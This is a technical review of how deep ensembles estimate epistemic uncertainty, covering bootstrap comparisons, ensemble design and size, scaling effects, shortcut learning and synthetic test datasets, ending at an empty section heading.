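*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) examines how much of the knowledge uncertainty a deep ensemble captures by comparing deep ensembles with the bootstrap, which imitates drawing a new training set by giving the existing examples random weights. Retraining on many reweighted sets shows how much the predictions depend on which examples are in the data. In a two-parameter logistic regression, simple enough to sample from the posterior directly, 100 bootstrap models gave nearly the same knowledge uncertainty as the posterior.

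They proved that the ratio of the two estimates tends to 1 as the training set grows, provided that the model meets certain conditions. In the same limit, with $n$ training examples,

$$\text{knowledge} \approx \frac{1}{2n}\sum_c \frac{\sigma_c^2}{p_c},$$

where $p_c$ is the true probability of class $c$ for the input and $\sigma_c^2/n$ is the variance of the model's estimate of it. For the two-class region above, this reduces to $1/(2n)$ whatever the split, which gives 0.005 for 100 labels against the exact 0.0049.

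Jain and Bates then divided the bootstrap estimate for neural networks into a part due to the random seeds and a part due to the reweighted data. For three of four tasks, they trained 25 networks on the full data and 25 more on each of 25 reweighted versions. For ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, they used ten instead of 25. The table gives the average size of each quantity relative to the seed part, measured as the slope of a fitted line.

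| Task | Training examples | Reweighting part | Deep ensemble's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1.28 million | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| News topics | 120,000 | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Skin lesions, benign or malignant | 900 | 0.66 | 0.84 |

The deep ensemble's estimate closely matched the seed part, and the two ranked the test inputs in almost the same order (rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97). The seed part was the larger part in every task, and Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles work because they capture most of the knowledge uncertainty. The slopes imply that a deep ensemble's estimate would be roughly 88% of the bootstrap total on CIFAR-10 but about half on the skin lesions, where labels were scarcest.

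The theorem supports this conclusion less than it appears to. It assumes that one parameter setting is correct and that enough data would identify it, which Jain and Bates admit is doubtful for neural networks. If the assumption held, all training runs on the same large dataset would reach nearly the same predictions, and the seeds would contribute almost nothing. In the experiments the seeds contributed the most, so the networks did not meet the conditions of the proof. The bootstrap total is therefore a reasonable but unproven standard for these networks. The assumption also rules out the shoe example, in which parameter settings that agree on every digit differ on other inputs. If it held, enough digits would determine the prediction for a shoe, and disagreement would disappear on unfamiliar inputs too.

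### Disagreement that reflects the training procedure

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) starts with a problem where the correct amount of knowledge uncertainty is known. There are two possible inputs, A and B, and all the training data come from A, where the labels are fair coin flips. At B, a hidden switch sets the probability of a positive label to either 10% or 90%, with equal chance. Labels from A carry no information about the switch, so knowledge uncertainty at B stays at 0.368 nats however many the model is trained on. This is the total uncertainty of 0.693 nats minus 0.325, the entropy of a 10/90 prediction. Ten labels from B would bring it below 0.007 nats.

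In an ensemble sampled from the posterior, about half the members would predict 10% at B and half 90%, giving the correct disagreement of 0.368 nats. Young proves that networks trained on many simulated versions of such a problem, with the switch sometimes in one position and sometimes in the other, all converge on 50% at B with enough training, because that prediction has the lowest average penalty. Their disagreement then vanishes, as in the undecided ensemble. In ensembles of eight small networks, measured disagreement fell from 0.231 nats after brief training to 0.00035 after 3,000 times as much, while the true value remained 0.368.

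This proof depends on training that determines the prediction at B, as happens in models that learn from many simulated tasks. An ordinary digit classifier, by contrast, gets no training signal about shoes. Young's other theorem is closer to that case. It uses a linear model that predicts a number by multiplying each of the $d$ features of an input $x$ by a weight and adding the results. There are fewer training examples than features and the labels have no noise, so many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. Each member starts from random weights with mean zero and standard deviation $\alpha$, and gradient descent then adjusts them in small steps until the training error is zero.

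Gradient descent changes the weights only along directions that occur in the training inputs. Write $P_N x_\star$ for the part of a new input $x_\star$ that is at right angles to every training input. In that part, each member's prediction still depends on its initial random weights, and the variance of the predictions across members is

$$\alpha^2\,\lVert P_N x_\star\rVert^2,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ means squared length. Suppose there are two features and one training example, (1, 0) with the label 3. Every member learns a first weight of 3 and keeps its random second weight. All members predict 3 for (1, 0). For the input (1, 2) they predict 3 plus twice their second weight, so the variance is $4\alpha^2$.

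A Bayesian calculation starts from a prior on the true weights. If that prior is normal with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$, the correct posterior variance is

$$\tau^2\,\lVert P_N x_\star\rVert^2.$$

The ensemble's variance is $(\alpha/\tau)^2$ times the true variance. If $\tau$ is 1 and the developer starts the members at $\alpha = 0.1$, it is a hundredth of the true variance. If the prior fixes the weights exactly, the true variance is zero but the ensemble's variance can be any size. Young checked the formula with 60 features, 20 examples and 256 members. The measured variance differed from the formula by a median of 1.9%, and it matched the true variance only where $\alpha$ equaled $\tau$.

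Young concludes that disagreement tracks the training procedure and not the knowledge uncertainty. In the linear example, the training procedure does affect the size of the disagreement, but the pattern of disagreement still follows the knowledge uncertainty. The factor $(\alpha/\tau)^2$ is the same for every input, so the ensemble agrees on the training inputs, disagrees more as an input departs from them, and ranks new inputs exactly as the posterior does, provided the prior treats all directions alike. The ensemble can therefore identify the least familiar inputs, but setting a fixed threshold in nats or comparing ensembles with different initial weights can be badly misleading. Young notes that Osband and colleagues showed in 2018 how to correct the scale by drawing the initial weights from the prior and anchoring the training to them.

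### What the argument needs

Even exact samples from a posterior can agree on inputs unlike the training data. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) describes a model with only two hypotheses, which make different predictions for every input. Once there is enough data to tell which one is right, knowledge uncertainty disappears everywhere, including far from the data. For members to disagree there, the model has to be flexible enough that many parameter settings fit the training data but make different predictions elsewhere.

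Ensemble members also have to be flexible enough to fit the data, because an error they all share does not appear as disagreement. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, trained a deep ensemble on a curve that was steep and almost free of noise on the left, and smooth but noisy on the right. Regularisation, which discourages complicated solutions, kept the members from following the steep part. They all missed it in the same way, so knowledge uncertainty was low there, and the error raised the networks' estimate of the noise instead.

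Ensemble members will differ away from the training data only if the prior allows many different functions there. D'Angelo and Henning show this with Gaussian processes, Bayesian models that place a prior directly on functions and allow exact calculation. One common choice, the RBF kernel, makes the function's values similar at nearby inputs and nearly unrelated at distant ones. Knowledge uncertainty then starts at the same level everywhere and falls only around the training points, as it should in an ensemble. The prior implied by a very wide neural network with standard ReLU units has neither property. On a simple dataset with two clusters, its uncertainty followed the location of the data less closely than the RBF kernel's did. When such a model was trained to separate pairs of MNIST digits, its highest uncertainty on a test digit was far above its lowest uncertainty on a picture of clothing.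 This compares only the extremes, so it shows that the two groups overlap but not by how much.

A prior that leaves little uncertainty in regions without training data may still be the better one. D'Angelo and Henning fitted data from a repeating wave with the RBF kernel and with a periodic kernel, which assumes repetition. The periodic kernel had about half the error on held-out points (0.014 against 0.029). Because its predictions repeat the wave, it also remained confident far beyond the data, so its uncertainty no longer indicated where the training data ended. D'Angelo and Henning conclude that good generalisation and high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs can conflict.

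Finally, the members must differ in ways that more data could correct. The leftover random weights in the linear example qualify, because one labelled example in the missing direction would remove the difference. Jiménez and colleagues point out that training randomness can also produce differences that persist with unlimited data. Those differences would raise the score on clear digits, where the members lack no information. A deep ensemble can also miss differences that matter. On the skin lesions, reweighting the 900 training images changed the predictions about two-thirds as much as changing the seed did. Members that all train on the same images with the same image weights don't capture this variation.

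## Building an ensemble whose disagreement is informative

Training each member on its own sample of the data can make an ensemble worse, even though reweighting the skin-lesion images changed the predictions in ways that new random seeds did not. The standard method, bagging, draws as many examples as the training set contains, with replacement. Each example has about a 1/e, or 37%, chance of never being drawn. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) pointed out in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* that each member therefore learns from only about 63% of the distinct examples. Networks usually improve with more data, and bagging made the ensembles in their experiments worse.

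Their recipe, the deep ensemble, therefore trains every member on all the data and varies only the random seed. They recommend five members by default, each trained with a loss, such as log loss, that is lowest on average when the network predicts the true class probabilities.

*Why M Heads are Better than One* (2015) found that bagging lowers the accuracy of the averaged prediction compared with random starting weights alone, except in shallow models and those with a single best solution, such as logistic regression. When there is a single best solution, members with different starting weights all reach it, so only different data can make them differ. Accuracy doesn't measure how informative the disagreement is, so with only 900 training images, it would be worth training a bagged ensemble as well, to see which inputs the ordinary one misses.

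| Method | What differs between members | What they share | Cost of M members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Starting weights, order of examples | Data, network design | M trainings |
| Bagging | Also the choice of examples | Network design | M trainings on less data |
| Late branching | Order of the later examples | Data, design, early training | One early training, M late ones |
| Dropout at test time | Which units are switched off | One trained set of weights | One training, M runs per input |
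| Laplace approximation | Small random changes to the weights | One trained solution | One training, a curvature estimate, M runs per input |
| Different architectures | Network design, starting weights | Data and labels | M trainings |

### How early the members separate

The source of the randomness seems to matter little. *Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) trained ensembles on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and varied the starting weights, the grouping of examples into batches, and whether the training arithmetic was exactly repeatable. Each source alone produced about as much mutual information as the others, on both familiar and unfamiliar images. Without any of them, the members were identical and the mutual information was zero. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) found that,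 in small language models, varying the data order as well as the starting weights added only about 4% to the disagreement.

Sharing part of the training matters much more. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained one network up to a branching point, copied it, and continued each copy on the remaining data in a different order. If $b$ is the amount of training before the branch and $T$ is the total, the share of disagreement lost, compared with fully separate networks, is roughly

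$$0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}.$$

Ensemble members that share the first tenth of training lose about 31% of their disagreement, and members that share half lose 63%. Members that share 90% would lose 82%, though this extrapolates beyond the latest branch point tested, 62.5%. Training only small add-on matrices on top of a shared network, a common way to adapt language models with little compute, cut disagreement by a further factor of two to four.

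Dropout at test time and Laplace approximations start from a single trained network. Dropout switches off random units, so each run of the same network gives a slightly different prediction. A Laplace approximation measures how sharply the loss rises around the trained weights, fits a normal distribution to match, and draws new weights from it.

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, tested how much variety such methods find. They counted the test images on which two networks chose different labels and divided by the error rate, because less accurate networks can disagree more. Samples made with dropout, or drawn from normal distributions fitted to the weights from the last part of training, differed little from the network they came from. Separately trained networks differed far more at the same accuracy, and the gap widened with harder tasks and more powerful networks.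 Fort and colleagues did not test the Laplace approximation, but Ravanbakhsh and colleagues expect the same limit for any method that explores only the area around one solution.

Ensemble members with different architectures seem likely to disagree more than members that differ only in their seeds, but some of the extra disagreement may only mean that one design is worse. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that when members differ in ability, an ensemble can beat its average member without beating its best one. The members also all share the same training data, so a mislabelled or missing kind of example affects every one of them.

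Rewarding members for being different does not help either. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023) compared about 600 ensembles and found that prioritizing diversity over the members' own accuracy was counterproductive for modern classifiers. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues added a diversity penalty, disagreement rose at every network size, but the members' predictions got worse by nearly as much as the ensemble gained. This disagreement mostly comes from making the members worse, so it does little to identify unfamiliar inputs.

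### How many members

Small ensembles underestimate knowledge uncertainty. When disagreement is mild, an ensemble of $M$ members gives on average $(M-1)/M$ of the value that an unlimited one would give, which is 50% for two members, 80% for five, 90% for ten and 99% for 100. This fraction is the same for every input, so the underestimate does not change which inputs score highest.

Noise from using a finite number of members changes how inputs rank by disagreement. With two classes and predictions that vary roughly normally across members, a variance estimated from $M$ members has a typical relative error of $\sqrt{2/(M-1)}$, which is 71% with five members, 47% with ten and 14% with 100. Five members can therefore separate a clear 7 from a shoe, whose scores differ by a large factor, but they cannot reliably rank two inputs whose true scores differ by a third.

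Most experiments show quickly diminishing returns:

- In *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026), going from five members to ten raised one ensemble method's AUROC by 0.007 to 0.010 on each of five sets of unfamiliar images. On photographs of house numbers it went from 0.943 to 0.953.
- *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) found on multiple-choice questions that four members generally estimated knowledge uncertainty as well as ten.
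- *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* used members that are small output networks on top of one shared text model. The correlation that grades its knowledge estimate rose from 0.19 with three members to 0.29 with five, but only to 0.32 with twenty. Twenty members took 4.8 times as long to train as one, and five took 1.8 times as long.
- In *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026), members that differed only in the last layer learned to read house numbers and then had to flag CIFAR-10 photographs. With larger ensembles, the pairwise KL scores of familiar images moved into a range that some unfamiliar photographs also occupied.

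In a September 2026 experiment, Christensen and colleagues varied the number of members in ensembles of EfficientNet-B0, a compact image model with 4 million parameters. The unfamiliar inputs were the last three classes of MNIST (the digits 7, 8 and 9) and of CIFAR-10 (horses, ships and trucks), which they left out of training. Adding members improved detection of these inputs with both knowledge and data uncertainty, but did not make knowledge uncertainty clearly better than data uncertainty. Knowledge uncertainty also became a larger share of the total, though much of that rise came from the shortfall in small ensembles that the jackknife corrects.

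Five members are a reasonable start, and ten are worth the money if people will act on individual scores. A hundred separately trained networks would rarely be worth the cost. Better predictions alone don't justify paying for an ensemble. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared language-model ensembles with single larger models of the same total cost, and most of the ensembles predicted worse, although the gap narrowed with scale.

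### Why large networks disagree less

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that knowledge uncertainty on MNIST fell as networks grew, with the training set held fixed. This is unexpected because a network with more parameters can fit the same data in more ways, which should make an ensemble of larger networks disagree more. The two researchers trained ensembles of ten simple networks with two hidden layers, varying the width of those layers and the number of training images. They also tested dropout, with 30 random runs per image.

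On CIFAR-10, knowledge uncertainty should have peaked in large networks trained on few images, but it was low there, which is the "hole" in the title. Accuracy did not drop in the larger networks, so it did not reveal the problem. Fellaji and Pennerath then used knowledge uncertainty to tell CIFAR-10 images from house numbers. This worked well for large networks trained on plenty of data. In the hole, the AUROC fell below 0.5, which means that unfamiliar images tended to score lower than familiar ones. The same happened for small networks trained on plenty of data, and the researchers could not explain why.

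Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, suggests that a large network already acts as an average of many sub-models. Suppose a network's probability for a class is the mean of $k$ sub-models' probabilities $s_1, \dots, s_k$, and that these vary independently from one training run to the next, each with variance $\sigma^2$. The variance between networks is then

$$\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}s_j\right)=\frac{1}{k^2}\cdot k\sigma^2=\frac{\sigma^2}{k}.$$

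When the networks' predictions are close together, knowledge uncertainty is approximately half the sum, over the classes, of this variance divided by the averaged probability, so it also falls about $k$-fold. Real sub-models are not independent, because they share inputs and train together. If every pair has correlation $\rho$, the variance is $\sigma^2\left(\rho + (1-\rho)/k\right)$, which never drops below $\rho\sigma^2$.

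The shoe shows what this does to the two uncertainties. Take the three-digit classifier again, and let each sub-model give 0.96 to a digit that it picks at random and 0.02 to each of the others. For a very large ensemble of networks that each average $k$ such sub-models, the values in nats are:

| Sub-models per network | Total | Data | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.099 | 0.196 | 0.903 |
| 2 | 1.099 | 0.583 | 0.515 |
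| 10 | 1.099 | 1.004 | 0.095 |

The sub-models disagree as much as before, but their disagreement is now inside each network, so the formula counts it as data uncertainty. With ten sub-models per network, the shoe's uncertainty scores resemble those of an ambiguous digit.

Kirsch trained 24 networks separately on CIFAR-10, grouped them into twelve pairs, eight triples and so on up to two groups of twelve, and treated each group's average as one ensemble member. The averaged prediction of all 24 is the same however they are grouped, so total uncertainty cannot change. As the groups grew, knowledge uncertainty on images of house numbers shrank, and its AUROC for detecting them slowly declined. Knowledge uncertainty shrinks both because larger groups average away more disagreement and because there are fewer groups to compare. When disagreement is mild, the remaining knowledge uncertainty is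 proportional to the number of groups minus one, so twelve pairs would keep about 48% of the ungrouped value and two groups of twelve about 4%.

Kirsch looked for sub-models inside a single wide MNIST network by searching for ten masks, each of which kept some of the network's weights and removed the rest. The search rewarded masks that differed from each other and sub-models that fitted the training digits, and it left the weights unchanged. The ten sub-models recovered most of the knowledge uncertainty of ten separately trained networks of the same width. However, the entropy of their averaged prediction was worse at detecting clothing images than the entropy of the original network. Kirsch considers the result consistent with his account but not proof of it, because a search that rewards differences might also create some that played no part in the original network.

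His experiment on network width shows that less disagreement need not mean worse detection. He trained ensembles of ten networks on MNIST, the narrowest with 64 and 32 units in its hidden layers:

| Width | Knowledge uncertainty, digits | Knowledge uncertainty, clothing | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.824 |
| ×4 | 0.023 | 0.192 | 0.840 |
| ×32 | 0.011 | 0.110 | 0.847 |
| ×128 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.848 |

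As the networks got wider, disagreement on clothing halved, but disagreement on digits fell to about a quarter, so the two groups became slightly easier to separate. A threshold chosen for the narrowest networks would miss much of the clothing at the largest width, but a new threshold would work at least as well there as the old one did on the narrowest networks. Total uncertainty had a slightly higher AUROC than knowledge uncertainty at every width.

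Christensen and colleagues found a similar pattern in EfficientNets from B0 to B6, which has 41 million parameters. As the networks grew, knowledge and data uncertainty both fell, while accuracy and detection improved. Knowledge uncertainty fell faster, to about 20% of total uncertainty for the largest networks, and data uncertainty was often the better detector. The gap in attainable values may be part of the reason.

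Disagreement declines more gently in language models, which in effect classify the next piece of text. Across 72 comparisons of public models, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement falls as a small power of the number of parameters. Over all their models, ten times as many parameters reduced it by roughly 17% to 37%. The error that remained after combining the members fell faster, by about 32% to 53%, so disagreement reflected a growing share of what the models could still learn. This is consistent with the EfficientNet result, which compares disagreement with total uncertainty, including ambiguity that no model can remove. The estimate for language models depends on how much of the text is inherently unpredictable, which nobody knows exactly.

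Size may not be the only cause of collapse. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that ensemble members of standard graph neural network designs had different weights but computed nearly the same function. Even on shifted data, where errors grew, the ensemble improved log loss by less than 3%.

*On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes adding a term to the training loss that pulls different members towards different classes. In simple networks, this made knowledge uncertainty fall with more data and rise with network size, as theory predicts, without hurting performance. The term was designed to produce only the first trend, and the paper has no explanation for the second.

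### Cues that every member learns

Separately trained members can also make the same mistake because they all learned the same shortcut, a feature that works on data like the training set and fails elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a network trained to tell stars from moons. In its training images, an object's position happened to match its type, and the network learned position instead of shape. If every member learned this shortcut, they would all confidently call a star in the moons' usual place a moon, and the knowledge uncertainty would be near zero. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Agree to Disagree* that the usual training methods favour simple features and so limit how diverse the members can be.

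Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, planted shortcuts in MNIST and found that the networks in an ensemble mostly disagreed. They sorted the digits 1 to 9 into three classes (1–3, 4–6 and 7–9) and coloured the training images red, green or blue by class, or, in a subtler version, coloured only one pixel. They then showed ensembles of three networks plain images of 0, a digit that was not in training, and examined the 20% of predictions with the least confidence.

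Without a shortcut, the members disagreed to varying degrees on the zeros. When 95% or 100% of the training images were marked with colour, the members disagreed almost completely, each with near-total confidence. However, accuracy on ordinary digits without colour dropped from 97% to 41% when every training image was coloured. The members agreed in only one setting, where every training image had the single coloured pixel, and only late in training.

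The test images had no colour, which probably explains the contradictions. Networks that rely on colour have no useful cue without it, so their predictions differ arbitrarily. Every member would most likely have confidently assigned a red zero to the class 1–3. Wimmer and colleagues did not run that test, but they accept that members might all adopt the same shortcut and never disagree. Disagreement can therefore reveal a shared shortcut when the cue is missing, but the shortcut can go undetected when the cue is present because the members agree.

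Pagliardini and colleagues train members to agree on the labelled data and disagree on out-of-distribution data, so that later members have to use features that earlier ones did not. They report less shortcut learning and better detection of unfamiliar inputs. Unlike a penalty on the training examples, this method encourages disagreement where no label contradicts it. But the developer has to supply suitable unfamiliar data, and the members may not learn to disagree on other kinds of input.

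### Checks before relying on the scores

Good calibration, meaning that events given a 70% probability happen 70% of the time, is not enough. Young points out that members who all predict 50% in the problem with the hidden switch pass every calibration test, although their disagreement is zero when it should be large. More direct checks are:

1. **Compare the members.** If two make identical predictions, they probably had the same seed. If one is much less accurate than the rest, retrain it, because it will raise the score on inputs that the others understand.
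2. **Split the ensemble in half.** Score the same inputs with each half and compare the rankings. If they differ a lot, the ensemble needs more members.
3. **Leave out some classes.** Retrain without them, as Christensen and colleagues did, and see whether knowledge uncertainty finds the missing classes better than data or total uncertainty does. If not, separating the two adds nothing for this purpose.
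4. **Include ambiguous examples in training.** Kirsch's narrowest networks, trained on ordinary MNIST, averaged 0.183 on a set with ambiguous digits, not far below the 0.228 for clothing. An ensemble that has never seen a scrawl can disagree about it much as it does about a shoe.
5. **Change the training settings.** Train a second ensemble with larger starting weights or for longer. The scores may shift, but the least familiar inputs should stay at the top.
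6. **Plant the suspected cue.** Put a hospital's label or a typical background on unfamiliar images. If knowledge uncertainty drops sharply, the members are relying on the cue.
7. **Choose the threshold last.** Set it on the final ensemble, and set it again whenever the network size, the number of members or the training data changes.

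## Checking the pattern on data built to show it

Generated data is a better first test of an ensemble than photographs, because the developer knows exactly how ambiguous each generated input is. The usual choice is a classification problem with only two input features, so every possible input is a point on a plane. Some of the classes overlap, and large parts of the plane contain no training data.

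Suppose each class is a round cloud of points from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and all classes are equally common. If $m_c$ is the centre of class $c$, Bayes' rule gives the correct probability of that class at any point $x$:

$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp\!\left(-\lVert x-m_c\rVert^2/2\sigma^2\right)}{\sum_k \exp\!\left(-\lVert x-m_k\rVert^2/2\sigma^2\right)}.$$

Suppose two classes have centres ten units apart, and a point lies one unit from the line halfway between them. With $\sigma = 1$, the nearer class has a probability of 0.99995, and the entropy is about 0.0005 nats. With $\sigma = 4$, the nearer class has a probability of 0.65, and the entropy is 0.647 nats, close to the 0.693 of an even split. The developer can therefore map the true data uncertainty before training anything.

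The developer draws the ensemble's maps by running every member on a fine grid of points that extends well beyond the data. Separate maps colour each point by its total, data and knowledge uncertainty. A grid of 200 by 200 has 40,000 points, which small networks process in seconds. The ensemble passes if data uncertainty is bright along the overlaps, while knowledge uncertainty is dark across the whole training region, including the overlaps, and bright outside it. Total uncertainty should be bright both along the overlaps and outside the training region.

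The three maps need the same colour scale. If the software stretches each map to its own range, 0.05 nats in one can look as bright as 0.9 nats in another. Far from the data, the formula is no longer the right standard for the ensemble. It gives a nearly certain answer at most distant points, but the ensemble has no training data there to learn it from, so its members should disagree.

### Distinct and overlapping classes

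Malinin and Gales used this kind of data in 2018 to show why total uncertainty is not enough. They placed three round classes at equal distances from each other, once with $\sigma = 1$, which kept the classes distinct, and once with $\sigma = 4$, which made them overlap. Their model was a Prior Network with one hidden layer of 50 units. A Prior Network is a single network that returns a Dirichlet distribution over class probabilities for each input, whereas an ensemble returns a few samples. The Dirichlet extends the Beta distribution to more than two classes.

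When the classes were distinct, total uncertainty was low over the data and high elsewhere, so it alone could identify unfamiliar points. When the classes overlapped, total uncertainty was high both in the overlap and far from all the data, which made ambiguous points hard to tell from unfamiliar ones. Differential entropy, which measures how spread out the Dirichlet distribution is, stayed low over the whole training region and high outside it.

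A Dirichlet has one positive parameter per class, and larger parameters make it narrower. With parameters chosen for illustration, the values in nats are:

| Location | Parameters | Total | Knowledge | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where all three classes overlap | (100, 100, 100) | 1.099 | 0.003 | −4.52 |
| Far from the data | (1, 1, 1) | 1.099 | 0.265 | −0.69 |

The averaged prediction is an even split in both rows, so total uncertainty is identical. The other two measures depend on how far the plausible predictions lie from that average. (Differential entropy can be negative because it describes a continuous distribution.)

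This experiment provides little evidence about whether an ensemble would pass. A Prior Network is trained towards a flat distribution on out-of-distribution points, which the developer has to supply. Ensemble training has no such target, so the members have to differ on those points without it.

Malinin and Gales also tested a noisy version of MNIST, this time including an ensemble made with dropout. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 3 to training and test images whose pixel values ran from −1 to 1. The unfamiliar images came from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. Without noise, the dropout ensemble's total uncertainty detected them with an AUROC of 0.988 and its knowledge uncertainty with 0.993. With noise, the AUROC fell to 0.584 for total uncertainty and 0.791 for knowledge uncertainty. Knowledge uncertainty was clearly the better detector on noisy images,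 but it still ranked a familiar image as more uncertain than an unfamiliar one in about one pair in five.

The Prior Network's differential entropy barely fell, to 0.998, but its mutual information dropped to 0.223, far below chance. Both numbers come from the same Dirichlet, so whether a model passes can depend on the measure used.

### Spirals, and one network that copies an ensemble

In 2019, Malinin and colleagues moved to a harder shape, three spiral arms from a common centre. Each arm is one class with 1,000 training points. Both the noise and the distance between the arms grow towards the outside, so the classes overlap in definite regions of the plane. They trained 100 networks from different random starting weights and mapped all three uncertainties. The ensemble's error on new points was 12.4%, compared with 13.2% for the average member. Much of that error probably comes from the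 overlap, which no classifier can remove.

They wanted the maps mainly as a standard for something else. Running 100 networks on every input is expensive, and a common remedy is distillation, which trains one network to reproduce the ensemble's averaged prediction. This keeps most of the accuracy but loses the spread, and so the knowledge uncertainty. They proposed distilling the spread as well, by training a Prior Network on the members' separate predictions. If $p_1(x), \dots, p_M(x)$ are the members' predictions for a training input $x$ and $\alpha(x)$ are the Dirichlet parameters that the new network returns, training maximises

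$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \ln \mathrm{Dir}\big(p_m(x);\, \alpha(x)\big),$$

averaged over the training inputs. In words, the network learns to return a Dirichlet that could plausibly have produced all the members' predictions.

The ensemble members' predictions on training points mostly lie in the corners of the triangle of class probabilities, while an untrained Prior Network returns distributions centred in the middle. Because the two hardly overlap at first, training is difficult, so the researchers flattened both sets of predictions at the start and gradually returned them to normal.

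The distilled network's error was 12.5%, close to the ensemble's. Its data-uncertainty map was right, and near the spirals it split total uncertainty correctly into data and knowledge uncertainty. But far from any training point, its knowledge-uncertainty map had patches of low uncertainty, which the researchers called "dark holes". The network had learned how the ensemble behaves on the spirals, but its training did not determine its output elsewhere. Ensemble members trained on digits can disagree about a shoe for the same reason, but a single network has no other members whose disagreement would reveal the problem.

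To fix this, the ensemble was also run on points sampled from a thick ring around the spirals, far from the data. Adding these predictions to the distillation data closed the holes and raised the error only from 12.47% to 12.5%. The added points need no labels because the ensemble's predictions are the targets, but the developer has to decide where to put the ring.

A Dirichlet also can't reproduce every kind of disagreement. For the shoe on which three members each give probability 0.96 to a different digit, the best-fitting Dirichlet has all three parameters at about 0.32. Its total uncertainty matches the ensemble's 1.099, but its data uncertainty is 0.544 where the ensemble's is 0.196, because a smooth distribution must put some weight on the less confident predictions between the corners. Malinin and colleagues found a related mismatch on photographs, where their distilled network gave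 higher uncertainties than the ensemble on unfamiliar images. It still ranked them about as well when its training included extra photographs that served the same purpose as the ring.

### Five networks on a line, and two moons

Mukhoti and colleagues built a dataset with one input feature, so each ensemble member's prediction can be plotted as a curve. The labels are 0 or 1, and both occur for inputs between −4.5 and −3.5 and between 3.5 and 4.5. There are no training points between −2 and 2. They trained five networks on this data.

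In the two ambiguous stretches, all five networks gave each label a probability near one half, so each had high entropy and the networks agreed. In the gap, the networks disagreed. Some gave nearly all the probability to one label, some to the other, and some split it about evenly. The check passed because knowledge uncertainty was high only in the gap, while total uncertainty was high in the gap and in both ambiguous stretches.

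In the same paper, an ensemble failed on Two Moons, a standard dataset of two interlocking crescents with one class each. The ensemble, three networks trained on 2,000 points, had high total uncertainty only along the boundary between the crescents. Far from the data, total uncertainty was low, so knowledge uncertainty, which can't exceed it, must have been low too. Mukhoti and colleagues say ensembles are known to do badly on this dataset because it is so simple that all the members generalise in the same way.

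Drawing many networks from the posterior can help, but the result depends heavily on the network's design. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, sampled 2,000 small networks for the two-moons problem with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which approaches the exact posterior if it runs for long enough. To score knowledge uncertainty as well as map it, Klein estimated the density of training points across the plane, labelled the sparse regions out-of-distribution and calculated the AUROC for detecting them. Only the activation function, the curve that each unit applies to its input, changed between runs.

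| Activation function | Accuracy | AUROC of knowledge uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Sine | 86.1% | 0.966 |
| ReLU | 89.7% | 0.855 |
| Tanh | 90.2% | 0.750 |
| Sigmoid | 90.5% | 0.476 |

The most accurate of these designs was the worst at recognising regions with no data, and did worse than chance. A developer choosing by accuracy would have picked the design whose ensemble members agree far from the data.

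Klein's maps also showed high knowledge uncertainty where it should be low. This happened with every activation function in the band between the crescents, which lies inside the training region and has ambiguous labels. One likely cause is that each member draws a steep boundary in a slightly different place. Between two such boundaries, one member may give 95% to the first class and another 95% to the second. Their knowledge uncertainty is then 0.495 nats out of a total of 0.693, even though there are labelled points all around. High knowledge uncertainty where classes overlap can therefore mean that the members need more data to agree on where the boundary is.

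### Ambiguous digits and clothing

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so nobody can draw a map of its input space. Mukhoti and colleagues instead built an image version of the test, with three groups of pictures that stand for the three regions of the map. Ordinary MNIST digits are the clear inputs, Ambiguous-MNIST digits fall in the overlap, and Fashion-MNIST clothing images lie outside the training region. The networks train on Dirty-MNIST, a mixture of the ordinary and ambiguous digits.

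They made the ambiguous digits in four steps:

1. They took a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and can rebuild an image from such a list. They blended the lists of two different digits and rebuilt an image from the blend, which looks partly like each.
2. They ran an ensemble trained on ordinary MNIST on the new image and drew several labels at random from its class probabilities. An image with 50% on 1 and 50% on 7 therefore gets a mixture of both labels.
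3. They used the ensemble's knowledge uncertainty to remove "junk" images that resemble no digit.
4. They balanced the rest so that every class covers a wide range of entropies.

This produced 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. Dirty-MNIST adds the same number of ordinary digits, for 120,000 training and 20,000 test images. The researchers then discarded the networks that had made the labels and trained new ones.

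Step 3 makes the test easier to pass because it removes images on which one ensemble's members disagreed, and another ensemble's members are likely to agree on the images that remain. Agreement on ambiguous digits is half of what the test is meant to check. The labels also come from networks rather than people, so the test treats an earlier ensemble's predictions as the correct data uncertainty.

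### Why one network is not enough

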